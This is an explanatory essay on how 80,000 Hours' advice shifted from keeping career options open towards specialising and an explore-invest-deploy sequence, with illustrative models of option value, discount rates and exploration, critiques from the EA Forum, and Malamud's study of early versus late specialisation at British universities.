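# Keeping Options Open or Specialising Early in Careers Aimed at Social Impact

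## Why 80,000 Hours first advised keeping options open

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It is named after the rough number of working hours in a career (forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years). Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011 and ran it for about a year as High Impact Careers, according to the *80,000 Hours* entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, which uses of time and money help others most. According to the 80,000 Hours website, both founders were then finishing their studies at Oxford and trying to choose careers for themselves.

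The charity 80,000 Hours writes mainly for graduates who have most of their working lives ahead of them, and so have many options to lose. Ohanian (2015), in *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*, described its audience as "top graduates" when the start-up programme Y Combinator took it on. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, gives the age range as 20 to 35 in *80,000 Hours*. Today 80,000 Hours (2026) concentrates on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but in 2015 it still described a community involved in many causes, "from scientific research to social justice". A cause here means a problem one might work on, such as global health or climate change.

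Someone who wants to help but does not yet know where can start with direct work, meaning a job that itself tackles a pressing problem, or build career capital first. In *Career capital*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours defines career capital as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later: skills, connections, credentials, character, and enough savings to live for a while without income.

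Some career capital is flexible, or transferable, such as clear writing, which helps in almost any job. Other career capital is specialist, or narrow, such as knowing how mosquitoes become resistant to insecticide, which is very useful in malaria control but of little use elsewhere. The argument for flexible career capital rests on option value, the expected gain from being able to switch to a better path when one appears. It also depends on personal fit, which is how well a person can expect to perform in a path compared with other people in it. Few people know their personal fit at 22.

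### The reasons for flexibility

80,000 Hours made its early case for keeping options open in two articles. *How important is keeping your options open?* appeared in July 2013, and *Why and how to keep your options open* added practical advice and a calculation in November 2014.

The 2013 article starts with the career choices of elite graduates. At Princeton, more than 30% were going into finance. Unpublished research by Aspen Impact Careers had suggested that the biggest reason for choosing finance or consulting was a wish to keep options open, since employers in both fields market their entry-level jobs as general training. 80,000 Hours thought this was a reasonable motive, and a stronger one for people who want to do good, because they must find out which cause is most effective and where they could contribute most, as well as what suits them.

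80,000 Hours advised staying flexible mainly because it expected knowledge of causes to improve. Systematic research into which problems are most pressing had barely begun. 80,000 Hours dated it to after 2000, when GiveWell (a charity evaluator), the Gates Foundation and several research groups were founded. If causes differ greatly in effectiveness and their ranking is still new, another cause may well overtake the one now ranked first, and people who cannot switch to it will miss the chance to do more good.

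People also learn what they are good at. 80,000 Hours knew of no highly reliable general way to predict this, so it recommended trial and error. It gave the example of an acquaintance who took a specialised hospitality degree and discovered several years later that he hated working in hotels.

People's values also change, which can alter how they rank causes as much as new evidence can. Someone who comes to care more about animals relative to humans might switch from supporting GiveWell's recommended charities to supporting animal charities. In a February 2015 post, 80,000 Hours added that people's personalities and preferences will probably change more over a decade than they expect.

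Last, the world changes. Someone retiring in 2013 would have started work when the big issue was nuclear war and neither AIDS nor climate change was considered a huge problem. The available jobs change too. Forty years before the 2014 article, telephone operator and travel agent looked like safe occupations, and few people foresaw the rise of software engineering.

These reasons support different choices. New knowledge about causes, changes in one's values and changes in the world are all reasons to build skills that transfer between problems. The need to learn what one is good at is a reason to try different kinds of work, however specialised, as long as they are easy to leave. A year in a malaria laboratory may teach someone more about their fit for research than a year in a bank would, while building fewer transferable skills.

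80,000 Hours gave two reasons against keeping options open. First, having an impact now is more inspiring than putting it off, so people who fear losing motivation may do better to start straight away. Second, some knowledge about causes comes only from trying things, so somebody has to commit to a cause before others can learn from the result. 80,000 Hours thought the second reason was minor because it expected most new information to come from research. That seems to dismiss the reason too quickly where careers are concerned. It is hard to learn through research alone whether a young field can use more people, so those who wait to find out are relying on others to join first.

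### The GiveWell poll

To quantify the gain from better knowledge, the 2013 article used predictions of how much more effective GiveWell's top recommendation would be in two years. The predictions came from several people who had worked on prioritisation research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours. Their answers ranged from 50% to 300%, and several of them expected increases of that size to continue for well over two years.

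The article converts this into a loss of impact for someone who can't switch. If the best option becomes 50% more effective, a person stuck with the old one achieves 1/1.5 of what they could have, a loss of a third. If it becomes 300% more effective, they achieve a quarter, a loss of 75%. 80,000 Hours gave the range as 30–70% of annual impact. It then estimated that if improvement continued for ten years, someone able to switch would have six times the impact of someone who was not. That figure is consistent with the best option doubling in effectiveness every two years. If the original option yields 1 unit per two-year period, then over five periods the person who switches achieves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and the person who stays achieves 5. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.6 with the poll's lowest answer and about 68 with its highest.

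The poll's respondents were forecasting where a donation would do the most good, so their forecasts apply directly to careers in fundraising and to earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours thought it was less clear whether they applied to other work, because so few people had studied the impact of careers that progress might come easily, but a career is harder to evaluate than a donation. It concluded that for most of its readers flexibility mattered at least about as much as immediate impact, and several times as much for anyone who believed the poll's rate of progress applied to careers too.

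### The calculation: 8, 15 and 255

The appendix to the 2014 article extends the idea over a whole career. Suppose a person produces one unit of impact in every five-year period. Over forty years that makes eight periods and 8 units. Now suppose that after five years an option twice as good turns up and the person, having stayed flexible, takes it. The total is 1 + (7 × 2) = 15. If a further option, again twice as good, turns up every five years, the total is

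1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 255.

The arithmetic is correct, and the assumed rate of progress is modest compared with the poll, since even a 50% improvement every two years compounds to about 2.8 times in five. But 80,000 Hours wrote only that a doubling within five years was "likely", and the totals are correct only if it always happens. The figure of 255 is especially sensitive to this assumption. Half of it comes from the final five years, when the person is working in an option 128 times as good as the first, after changing paths seven times without ever being set back by inexperience. If the doublings stop after the second, the total is 27.

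The larger omission is that flexibility costs nothing in any of these sums. In life it usually costs something, because time spent on broadly useful skills is time not spent getting deep into one problem. 80,000 Hours did not put that cost into the calculation, but it is easy to do. Let flexibility reduce a person's output by a fraction *d* throughout the forty years, and let there be a single doubling after the first period, with probability *p*. The specialist, who cannot switch, still produces 8 units. The flexible person can expect (1 − *d*)(8 + 7*p*), so flexibility wins only if

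(1 − *d*)(8 + 7*p*) > 8.

When *d* is 20%, *p* has to be above about 29%. When *d* is 50%, no value of *p* is high enough, because even a guaranteed doubling gives half of 15, or 7.5.

The result depends heavily on how long flexibility reduces output. If the flexible person produces less only in the first five years and then does as well as anyone, the condition weakens to *p* > *d*/7.

| Output lost to flexibility (*d*) | Chance of a doubling needed if the loss lasts forty years | Chance needed if the loss lasts five years |
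|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 1% |
| 20% | 29% | 3% |
| 30% | 49% | 4% |
| 40% | 76% | 6% |
| 50% | cannot win | 7% |

In the five-year version, even a first period with no impact is worthwhile if the chance of a doubling is above one in seven. This version is close to 80,000 Hours' thinking in 2014, which was that people should spend a few years gaining general skills and then move. The forty-year version describes someone who never acquires a specialist's depth. Most real cases presumably lie between the two, and neither article contains an estimate of where.

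The result also depends on the assumption that specialists are stuck for life. Many of them retrain or find a use for their narrow skill in the new field. Suppose a specialist has an even chance of being able to take the better option when it appears, with no further loss. If flexibility causes a lasting loss of 20%, the chance of a doubling would then have to exceed about 76%, rather than 29%, for flexibility to be the better choice.

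All of this assumes that better options will arrive, and the evidence for that was the poll. The respondents were forecasting the success of their own field, and 80,000 Hours conceded in a note that they were probably biased. It maintained that even the lowest answer was a strong reason for flexibility. A single improvement of 50% would raise the forty-year total from 8 to 11.5, before subtracting any losses. GiveWell was more guarded about its own work. For 2014, it thought it only "moderately (not highly) likely" that its usual search for charities would find a better opportunity than its existing recommendations. It also warned that waiting was risky because it expected gifts to the charities it already recommended to do less good a year later.

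More recent experience also counts against the poll, at least in global health, where GiveWell's recommendations lay. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours says that the cost of saving a life has gradually risen because others have already taken up the most effective measures, and it expects a year's work on global health to achieve less in 2050 than in 2030. Anyone expecting the best opportunity to become 50% better every two years would have expected that cost to fall. But this evidence concerns only one cause, and the 2013 argument was chiefly about moving between causes. Shrinking opportunities in global health are a reason to help there sooner, but they also make it more valuable to be able to leave for a cause where opportunities are growing. Neither the poll nor the cost of saving a life measures how much people gain by switching causes.

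### What the advice meant in practice

In its 2014 article, 80,000 Hours advised readers to keep their options open by building communication and numerical skills, credentials that many employers recognise, and a broad network rather than a specialised one. It recommended trying corporate work such as consulting early, reasoning that moving from there into the social sector is easier than moving the other way. Similarly, because an academic career usually has to begin soon after a PhD, it advised testing other careers before or during the doctorate.

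80,000 Hours gave similar advice in its shorter pieces of the period. In a 2015 summary of its research on consulting, it described the job as a promising path that keeps options open and pays well, though it said it knew little about the direct good a consultant might do. It has since stopped recommending consulting as a generic first step. In December 2014, its first impression of Teach First, a British scheme that places graduates as teachers in schools in challenging circumstances, was that the scheme was a strong if demanding way to learn and build career capital.

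A public platform was another flexible asset, because a newspaper columnist can take up whichever cause turns out to matter. Savings were also flexible, since they let a person take a break, retrain or start an organisation. In November 2015, 80,000 Hours advised its readers to save enough to live on for 6 to 24 months. Donations are more flexible still, because a donor can redirect them to a newly discovered cause much more easily than anyone can change jobs. Earning to give, which 80,000 Hours emphasised heavily until about 2015, therefore had a justification besides the amount of good the donations did. Even a trader with no transferable skills can switch causes by moving all of their donations from malaria to animal welfare in an afternoon.

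80,000 Hours' 2014 article, *Why and how to keep your options open*, also tells readers to commit to paths in which they can excel. The blog post announcing it, which has the same title, rejects the idea that keeping options open means being non-committal or avoiding tough decisions. The article's predecessor had already observed that the best way to gain options is often to succeed at something. GiveWell's *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (2014) similarly recommends keeping options open and focusing on personal development early on, and adds that many people underestimate how much they can gain from doing outstanding work where they already are.

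80,000 Hours' current guide replaces the phrase "keeping your options open" with a sequence of career stages. The older phrase was easy to misread, and the idea behind it was also difficult to apply, because excelling usually takes years in one place and much of what a person learns there is most useful to similar employers. A consultant who does well enough to impress a charity has also become, to some extent, a specialist in consulting.

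## The turn towards specialised skills, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, some of 80,000 Hours' keenest readers were choosing consulting, software engineering or tech entrepreneurship to build career capital. 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely their best options, and its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) discusses this among the year's mistakes. It now considered narrow career capital usually more useful than flexible career capital for people focused on the problems it ranked highest. It advised most of them to enter a priority path directly, "or perhaps go to graduate school". Priority paths were the careers it was most enthusiastic about, such as AI policy or technical research on AI safety (how to keep advanced AI from causing harm). It considered consulting the best option only for people who were very uncertain what to aim for.

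### What 80,000 Hours said it had got wrong

Part of the new argument was that people often don't have to choose between having an impact and building career capital. In many jobs, people help with a problem straight away while gaining the skills and contacts that its field needs.

The other part was urgency. 80,000 Hours reported that discount rates on talent were high in some priority paths and seemed to have risen. The discount rate is how much value a year of someone's work loses for each year it is delayed. Suppose a person with forty working years can start now, or can first spend three years building skills and having no impact. Without discounting, the three years are worthwhile if they raise all later output by about 8%. The required increase is about 19% at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about 73% at 20% a year. These rates are only illustrations. 80,000 Hours' own evidence on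 discount rates was weak, and in its 2018 review it said it should have been more sceptical of its talent survey's results on them.

Entering a path directly often meant studying for it first. In 2017, 80,000 Hours recorded 50 career changes with a rating of 10, its highest at the time, and the largest group went into technical AI safety. It estimated that only 40% of the people who made these changes had already started to have an impact, compared with 72% the year before, because so many were entering graduate study. 80,000 Hours was therefore still willing for people to spend years building career capital, but wanted them to build a different kind. In the same review, it still encouraged people to gain some flexible career capital as a back-up, such as a master's degree in machine learning, which is useful even to someone who turns out not to suit AI safety research.

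80,000 Hours presented all this as people misunderstanding its views. But it also admitted that its career guide had overemphasised flexibility and that consulting and tech entrepreneurship had topped its career ranking, so readers who concluded that they should go into consulting had read the guide fairly accurately.

80,000 Hours promised a clarifying article in January 2018 and a rewritten guide later that year, but published neither in 2018. A critic on the EA Forum pointed out that the guide would still teach newcomers to build broad skills for a peak of impact in their forties, and that they would have to find the 2017 review to learn that 80,000 Hours now believed nearly the opposite. The critic also objected to blaming readers for the confusion, and added that the recommended careers were so competitive that most people who tried for them would end up in their backup plan, on which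 80,000 Hours offered little concrete advice.

80,000 Hours accepted in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, that the forum had "rightly criticised" the old page. It had drafted two major articles on career capital, but Todd had lacked the time to finish them, and the equivalent of one full-time person was maintaining hundreds of pages of written advice. The charity eventually put a note at the top of the page and conceded that it should have done so a year earlier. By then it described the problem differently, as a failure to communicate how its views had changed.

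### Consulting compared with direct work

80,000 Hours published a fuller correction in November 2019, *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths*. The article was mainly for longtermists, who think the most important effects of their actions are those on the very long-term future. 80,000 Hours estimated that someone who could get an offer from a top consulting firm would have at least a 65% chance of finding a better option by searching more widely. The alternatives included research posts at think tanks, jobs with members of Congress, graduate study in economics or machine learning, and work at AI companies, promising startups and nonprofits.

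80,000 Hours offered no data for the 65%. It also guessed that consulting is the best option for perhaps 10% of the people who might get such a job. Together, the guesses imply that a better option usually exists but that people will sometimes fail to find it. Searching is also risky because consultancies make offers around September, while other employers and graduate schools mostly decide between December and February. Students may have to turn down a good offer before knowing whether they will get another, so 80,000 Hours suggested testing the alternatives before the final year.

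Todd gave two examples in an interview that month, published the following March as *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020). Some readers who could have worked on AI policy at a top think tank were wondering whether to spend time at the accountancy firm PwC first. Another reader was choosing between consulting and a realistic chance of becoming a television magician in India. Todd preferred the think tank in the first case and magic in the second, because a successful magician would learn about the media, build an audience in an important country and stand out more than another consultant would.

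80,000 Hours tested the belief that strategy consulting builds better career capital by comparing it with a job at a good nonprofit working on a top problem. It chose consulting as the best of the prestigious corporate jobs, and the nonprofit job because people often consider it the worst direct route for career capital. If the nonprofit job did as well as consulting, the other direct routes should too.

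Consultants meet impressive colleagues and join a large network of former employees, but most of those contacts are other consultants or people in the industries their projects involve. Nonprofit staff meet more people who know about the problem they work on and might become collaborators or mentors. They also learn more about the problem itself. Consultants whom 80,000 Hours knew had learned about IT systems at Japanese banks and about sewage companies, knowledge that someone working on pandemics or AI policy seldom needs.

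80,000 Hours rated consulting as good for building skills, but not as useful as people suppose. It teaches communication, problem solving and professionalism, and the large firms have far bigger training budgets. But new consultants rarely manage anyone in their first few years, whereas junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers. Consultants also learn how to improve the systems of large organisations, while most of the organisations 80,000 Hours recommended had fewer than 50 employees and needed people who could set up systems.

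A consulting job is a widely recognised sign of ability, but 80,000 Hours thought that anyone who could get one could probably show the same ability in other ways, and that employers in its priority fields cared more about relevant experience. Consulting had a clear advantage only in how much people could save, and even then they often saved less than they had hoped because their colleagues earned and spent so much.

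This comparison is mostly judgement, supported by an informal look at people 80,000 Hours had advised over seven years. A number of them had taken prestigious corporate jobs and then returned to direct work. Most of these did not seem to have gained more useful skills, or reached higher positions, than people who had focused on impact throughout. Lewis Bollard, who had spent a year at the consultancy Bain before working on animal welfare at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought he had mainly learned about particular business sectors. He added that consulting could suit future donors and nonprofit managers. Todd also cited his own decision to turn down a job in finance and run 80,000 Hours, which he believed had given him better career capital.

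80,000 Hours gave no count of these cases and did not match people for ability. It looked at people who came back from corporate jobs, so it missed those who lost interest in social impact and any who rose high enough in business to do a great deal of good from there. The people who went straight into direct work may also have been unusually strong candidates, since there were fewer such jobs at the time. 80,000 Hours drew the suitably modest conclusion that corporate jobs had not clearly helped or harmed people's later careers. If the two routes do build equally good career capital, direct work is better because it also does good in the meantime, though 80,000 Hours thought that most people achieve little in their first job compared with later in their careers.

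It gave five reasons for having become less keen on consulting since 2015:

1. Its priority paths had shifted towards policy and research in niche areas, for which corporate jobs are not the best preparation.
2. It now placed less weight on earning to give.
3. It valued flexibility less. It was more confident about which problems were most pressing, had noticed that other options also provide good backups, and thought specialisation more useful for people who work as part of a community.
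4. It had watched more careers develop, and corporate jobs had not accelerated them as much as it expected.
5. It had concluded that people learn most by trying the paths that might be best for them in the long term, which for most of its advisees did not include consulting.

The third reason reverses the original case for flexibility, which assumed that better causes would keep appearing. But the first two are evidence that priorities change. In about four years, 80,000 Hours changed both the careers it recommended and its view of earning to give, so anyone who had specialised in its earlier favourites would have had reason to want other options. The list doesn't include urgency, which was one of the arguments for narrow career capital in 2017, but which 80,000 Hours was unsure how to weigh by 2019.

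The article still recommended consulting to people who were not a good fit for the alternatives, and to practical people who wanted to go into operations or government but could not find a good direct route. It also recommended it to people who wanted to keep earning to give open, and to anyone likely to be a top performer at the firm. 80,000 Hours thought consulting was more attractive in Europe, where there were fewer good startup jobs, and for work on global health or factory farming, where specialised knowledge matters less or money is scarcer. Students could also do an internship for the credential. The article advised consultants who had spent two or three years in the job to consider leaving, unless they were in roughly the top tenth of their intake or needed more savings. The current guide, 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, also does not dismiss the big firms,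 though it warns that AI could easily replace much junior office work.

### The overstated evaluation

Around the time of the consulting article, 80,000 Hours learned that it had overstated its effect on people's careers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at its largest funder (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving), had contacted some of the people who made the most valuable career changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without the organisation. Some described a much smaller role for it than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours wrote up its re-evaluation in November 2019 and released it in April 2020.

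One of the errors bears on when to specialise. 80,000 Hours took credit for speed-ups, cases in which it had helped someone make a move sooner than they otherwise would have. Griffes (2019), in *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, quoted the charity as saying that it had asked donors and researchers what it was worth to get someone into a senior position one to three years early. But it had not properly counted the career capital those people would have built in the meantime.

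The omission can matter a lot. Suppose someone moves two years early and produces one unit of impact a year, so the move seems to add 2 units. If two more years in their old job would have made them 10% more productive for the following ten years, moving early also forgoes 1 unit, half the apparent gain. Cotra's factor of two covers the whole evaluation, so it does not show how large this error was. It also does not show that the people who moved early were wrong to do so, since many jobs in a priority path build career capital just as fast.

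### Ngo's defence of credentials and networks

In March 2019, Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, challenged the new advice more directly in *The career and the community* (Ngo, 2019). He argued that most effective altruists should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, and that the movement overrated going straight to work at its own organisations after graduating. 80,000 Hours had recently written that the movement lacked people with specific skills, and Ngo worried that readers would pursue skills and neglect credentials, contacts and reputation. He was excited about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, partly because its founders had excellent networks and knew how American politics worked.

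Ngo also thought that outside employers offered most of the best mentorship, and that people who met only other effective altruists brought the movement few new contacts. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that experience gained elsewhere might make that graduate more than ten times as valuable in direct work. He also expected that if the movement's members rose to senior positions in many fields, they would notice opportunities its advisers had missed. Politics had become a recommended path only in the previous few years.

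Ngo's tenfold figure supports his argument less than it seems to. It compares an experienced person with a new graduate, but people also improve in direct work, and the figure does not measure whether they gain more from several years outside it than from the same years in it. His argument about social pressure is stronger. Jobs at effective altruist organisations carried high status in the community, and its most prominent members held them, so young people could come to see those jobs as the default even if no adviser said so.

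Ngo qualified nearly all of these claims. He called his estimate of the first-job period "very uninformed" and was very uncertain about the tenfold gain. He said that credentials are often overrated, that many people build career capital and never use it, and that losing one's altruistic motivation in an outside job is a serious concern. He also thought that people who were an excellent fit and learned fast should probably start direct work at once. Ngo and 80,000 Hours disagreed less in practice than their slogans suggest, since one of his examples of a good outside employer was a top think tank, which 80,000 Hours also listed as an alternative to consulting.

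### When specialising pays

Todd returned to the question in September 2020, while discussing what 80,000 Hours might be getting wrong in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Speaking for himself, he described the choice between specialist and transferable capital as a big uncertainty that could change much of the charity's advice.

Todd imagined two situations twenty years ahead. In one, today's best guess about the most pressing problems is still correct. In the other, a more pressing problem has appeared, which effective altruists call cause X. Whether to specialise depends on how likely each situation is, how much specialist capital helps with today's priorities, how useful it would be for cause X, and how much more good a year's work on cause X would do.

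He gave no numbers, so those in this model are only illustrative. Let *q* be the chance that today's priorities still hold. Specialist capital makes a person's work worth 3 units a year on those priorities, while transferable capital makes it worth 1.5 on any problem. Work on cause X does four times as much good as work on those priorities, but specialist capital is worth only 0.5 there.

If today's priorities hold, the specialist produces 3 and the generalist 1.5. If cause X appears, the generalist switches and produces 1.5 × 4 = 6. The specialist could switch and produce 0.5 × 4 = 2, but does better by staying put and producing 3. The specialist therefore gets 3 either way, and specialising wins if

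3 > 1.5*q* + 6(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be greater than 2/3.

Now give the specialist better backup options, so that their skills are worth 1.2 on cause X instead of 0.5. Switching then yields 4.8, which beats staying, and specialising wins if

3*q* + 4.8(1 − *q*) > 1.5*q* + 6(1 − *q*).

The threshold falls to about 0.44. If cause X is only twice as good as today's priorities, a generalist who switches to it produces 3, which is no more than a specialist who stays produces, so specialising is better whenever *q* is above zero.

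| Value of work on cause X, relative to today's priorities | Lowest *q* at which specialising wins, if specialist skills are worth 0.5 there | Lowest *q*, if they are worth 1.2 there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | above 0 | above 0 |
| 4 times | 67% | 44% |
| 10 times | 87% | 67% |

So the chance that priorities will change is by itself a weak reason to stay general. Staying general is better only if the new cause is much better and the specialist's skills transfer badly. It also depends on how far generalists lag behind specialists on today's priorities, which is much of what Ngo and 80,000 Hours disagreed about. If transferable capital is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold in the first example rises from 67% to 83%.

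The model covers only the years after cause X might appear, and specialists may have done more good than generalists before then. If the model also included an equally long earlier period, in which today's priorities certainly hold and the specialist produces 3 to the generalist's 1.5, the first threshold would halve to 1/3.

80,000 Hours had already seen how much backup options can matter. In 2017 it advised people to prepare for AI safety research. In early 2018 some leading researchers told it that candidates should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. It later settled on the top ten as the standard, so some of the people it had advised were following an outdated recommendation. But most of them were studying machine learning, which is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering and earning to give.

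Todd noted that many of the highest-impact careers eventually require specialist capital, and that the gains from it seem large. But he advised people who were unsure, or who needed both kinds, to get transferable capital first, because they could still specialise afterwards. For building transferable capital, he was more excited about journalism and the civil service, where people can move between problems, than about consulting.

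Ngo also thought specialising looked better for a community as a whole. He thought 10,000 experts in different fields would be more useful than 10,000 McKinsey consultants, though he would want some of both. A person who specialises in the wrong problem may lose much of the value of their training, but a community with specialists in many fields will probably have somebody ready for whichever problem turns out to matter. This works only if people choose different fields, and Ngo worried that effective altruists tend to crowd into whatever the community currently admires.

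## Exploring first and then committing, from 2020 onwards

In the same September 2020 interview, Todd worried that readers of 80,000 Hours' lists of top problems and careers might enter a listed path and become "pretty good, but not amazing" at it, when they could have been outstanding at something lower on the list or missing from it. He said 80,000 Hours tended to nudge people towards economics because a doctorate in it is useful in policy and global priorities research. But someone who only just succeeded in economics might have reached the top of psychology, where Todd thought they would do more good.

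Arden Koehler, who was interviewing Todd, replied that this was a matter of degree. If an economist does 1.5 times as much good as an equally capable psychologist, psychology is the better choice only for someone who would be more than 1.5 times as productive in it. Koehler also thought 80,000 Hours' emphasis on what the world needs might be a good corrective, since most careers advice focuses only on a person's strengths. Todd mostly agreed, but feared the keenest readers had heard the message too often.

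People have to find out what they are good at to give personal fit its proper weight. Todd thought they spent too long trying to predict this by thinking alone. He recommended a "ladder of tests", which starts with steps that take little effort, such as talking to someone in the job, and goes up to an internship.

### Choosing by aptitude

Holden Karnofsky (2021), a co-founder of GiveWell, suggested in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* that people start from kinds of work, which he called aptitudes, instead of a list of paths. They include running organisations, rising through a government bureaucracy, doing research, communicating ideas and founding new organisations. Many employers and causes need each of them, so people can develop one before deciding where to use it.

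Karnofsky argued mainly that focusing on aptitudes gives people quicker feedback. Whether a suitable job comes up in a particular cause is partly luck, so someone can chase one for years without learning whether they would be good at it. But someone who helps run an organisation can judge their progress from promotions and from how warmly close colleagues would recommend them. Karnofsky thought communicators could get a good idea of their promise within two or three years. He guessed that a person with an excellent fit for independent research would mostly reach the first milestones, such as persuading readers they respected of several new and important points, after a year of full-time work or two to three years at one day a week.

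An aptitude such as management takes years to build but transfers between causes. Aptitudes help less when a job requires knowledge of one problem or contacts in one field. Karnofsky warned that developing an aptitude does not guarantee a job working directly on longtermist goals.

### The three stages

80,000 Hours combined testing, skill-building and impact into a sequence of three stages. *3 key career stages*, part of a series the organisation stopped updating in 2023, calls them explore, invest and deploy. The career guides of 2023 and 2026 keep the sequence, with small changes to the names and ages.

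| Stage | Main priority | Typical age, 2023 guide | Typical age, 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Test promising long-term paths | 18–24 | 18–24 |
| Build career capital | Gain what most speeds progress in the chosen path, with a backup | 25–35 | 24–34 |
| Deploy | Use that career capital on pressing problems | 36 and over | 34 and over |

The ages are typical, and people can skip a stage or return to one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Kuhan, who helped start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative as a student and so went straight to deploying. A 40-year-old who changes career may go back to exploring.

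Both guides warn against making "keeping your options open" a goal. In the 2023 version of *How to make your career plan*, 80,000 Hours still saw some wisdom in the idea. But after advising thousands of people, the charity had seen some stay far too long in prestigious jobs they did not want. Others took a middling job over one that might have been outstanding, or used flexibility as an excuse not to think hard.

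The 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* says more bluntly that people who are deeply unsure what they want should try to find out, instead of taking a generic job and hoping the answer will come. As an exception, both versions allow people who remain extremely uncertain to build the best transferable career capital available. The 2026 version suggests this might mean joining a startup instead of Deloitte, a large professional services firm.

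The 2026 guide advises people not to wait until they are confident about the longer term before they stop exploring: "A reasonable guess is enough." How long to explore depends on how uncertain a person is and on their time horizon, so someone who expects AGI soon would explore for less time.

A simple model shows why a reasonable guess can be enough. Suppose a person has forty working years and tests one path a year, producing nothing in the meantime. Their fit for each path is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a test reveals it exactly. After *n* tests, the best path found has an expected fit of *n*/(*n* + 1). The person then works in it for the remaining years, so their expected output is

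(40 − *n*) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

One test gives an expected output of 19.5 units, three give 27.8, five give 29.2 and ten give 27.3. The first few tests are very valuable, but going from three to five adds only about 5%, and ten is worse than three. If each test takes three months instead of a year, the best plan is to make twelve tests, which takes only three years in total and raises expected output to 34.2. Real tests are less informative than the model's, which is a reason to explore for longer. But the model also leaves out that people become more productive with experience in a path, which is a reason to commit sooner.

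### Backup plans and reviews

The new advice is to limit the risk of a bet by preparing for its failure with an A/B/Z plan, which 80,000 Hours adapted from a book by Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Plan A is the route a person would most like to take, or a series of tests if they are still exploring. Plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and Plan Z is a temporary way to pay the bills if everything goes wrong.

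80,000 Hours illustrates this with Megan Cansfield, who was studying in Beijing when she decided to work on risks involving both AI and conflict between great powers. Her Plan A was to work her way up in the US government and advise on international agreements about AI. Consulting on China or Asia was only a backup, as part of Plan B, and Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations, a field that tends to do well in recessions. She saw an advertisement for a job as a social media analyst at the US embassy in Beijing and got it, and by 2025 she had a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Hers is a single success selected by 80,000 Hours, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

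The 2023 guide advises people to update their plans every one to three years as they learn more. Both guides suggest setting a date for a review, typically 6 to 24 months ahead. People can also tie the review to evidence. For example, an aspiring academic might reconsider if they have not published a certain number of papers by a certain date.

Reviews only help people who are willing to change course. In *Planning to adapt*, the charity 80,000 Hours describes meeting 21-year-olds who felt bound to a problem because they had taken a related degree. It thought they were overestimating how much a couple of years matters in a forty-year career. The same article repeats the older point that academia is hard to re-enter after a PhD. Option value therefore still matters in the newer advice, but mainly for deciding the order of steps.

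### Career capital is not a single quantity

The advice for the second stage is to build career capital, as if it were a measurable quantity. Adekoya, Tan and Michael B., in the EA Forum post *Should young EAs really focus on career capital?*, object that nobody has defined a unit of it. Unlike money, which buys almost anything, a particular set of skills and contacts gives access to only some jobs. A person choosing between a job that offers more career capital and one that offers more immediate impact cannot calculate which is better without knowing how they will use the career capital. They also argue that the most general option, such as consulting, is probably not the best preparation for any specific path.

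Even if that is true, general preparation can still be the best bet. Suppose someone is equally likely to end up in any of three paths. Preparing for one of them is worth 3 units in that path and 1 in each of the others, an average of about 1.7. General preparation worth 2 in every path beats that average, even though preparing for the right path would have been worth more. If general preparation is worth only 1.5, specialising is better. To know which case they are in, people have to name the paths and ask what employers in each would value. Someone who takes a generic job to avoid choosing has usually not done this.

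Adekoya and colleagues also question the idea that people do little good until later in life. They note that physicists who won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2008 did the winning work at an average age of 37, barely into the deploy stage. Many must have done it during the years that the guides assign to building career capital, so the two stages overlap heavily, at least in research.

### Early and late specialisation in ordinary careers

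Several studies of ordinary careers are relevant to exploring first and then committing, but none measures social impact. They measure success by outcomes such as wages, citations, film ratings and medals.

The closest thing to an experiment comes from British universities. English students traditionally chose a subject before they arrived and studied little else, while Scottish students took several subjects for two years before specialising. In *Discovering One's Talent*, Malamud (2009) used university records to compare 1980 graduates from the two systems who had full-time jobs a year later. Malamud sorted subjects and jobs into twelve broad fields and counted how many graduates had switched to a field unrelated to their degree.

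If university mainly teaches specific skills, Scottish graduates should switch more, because they have fewer such skills to lose. English graduates should switch more if university mainly helps people discover what suits them, because more of them find out too late. The second prediction was right. Scottish graduates had a switching rate of about 42% and were about 6 percentage points less likely to switch than English graduates. Because students choose where to study, Malamud based this estimate on where they had lived before university. Switching did not differ significantly between England and Wales, where students also specialise early, or between English and Scottish postgraduates, who specialise at the same point. These checks make it more likely that the timing of specialisation caused the gap.

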